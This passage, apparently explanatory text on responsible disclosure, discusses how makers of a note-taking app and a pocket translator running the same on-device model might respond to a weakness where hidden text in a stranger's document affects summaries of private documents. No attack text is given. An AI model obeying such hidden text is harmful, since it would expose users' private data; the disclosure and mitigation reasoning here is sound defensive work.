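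A note-taking app runs the same model on its users' phones. If the app checks its maker's server for settings, the maker can switch off summaries of several documents within days, then send the corrected model in an update on 20 July. If criminals start using the attack, the maker must warn the authorities within 24 hours and must also tell its users. Some phones will have automatic updates turned off, and the researcher can't wait for every phone to update.

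If a pocket translator uses the same model but cannot receive updates, its maker can only tell owners not to load documents from strangers alongside private ones. Owners need to know about the weakness to follow that advice, but they have no use for the hidden text.
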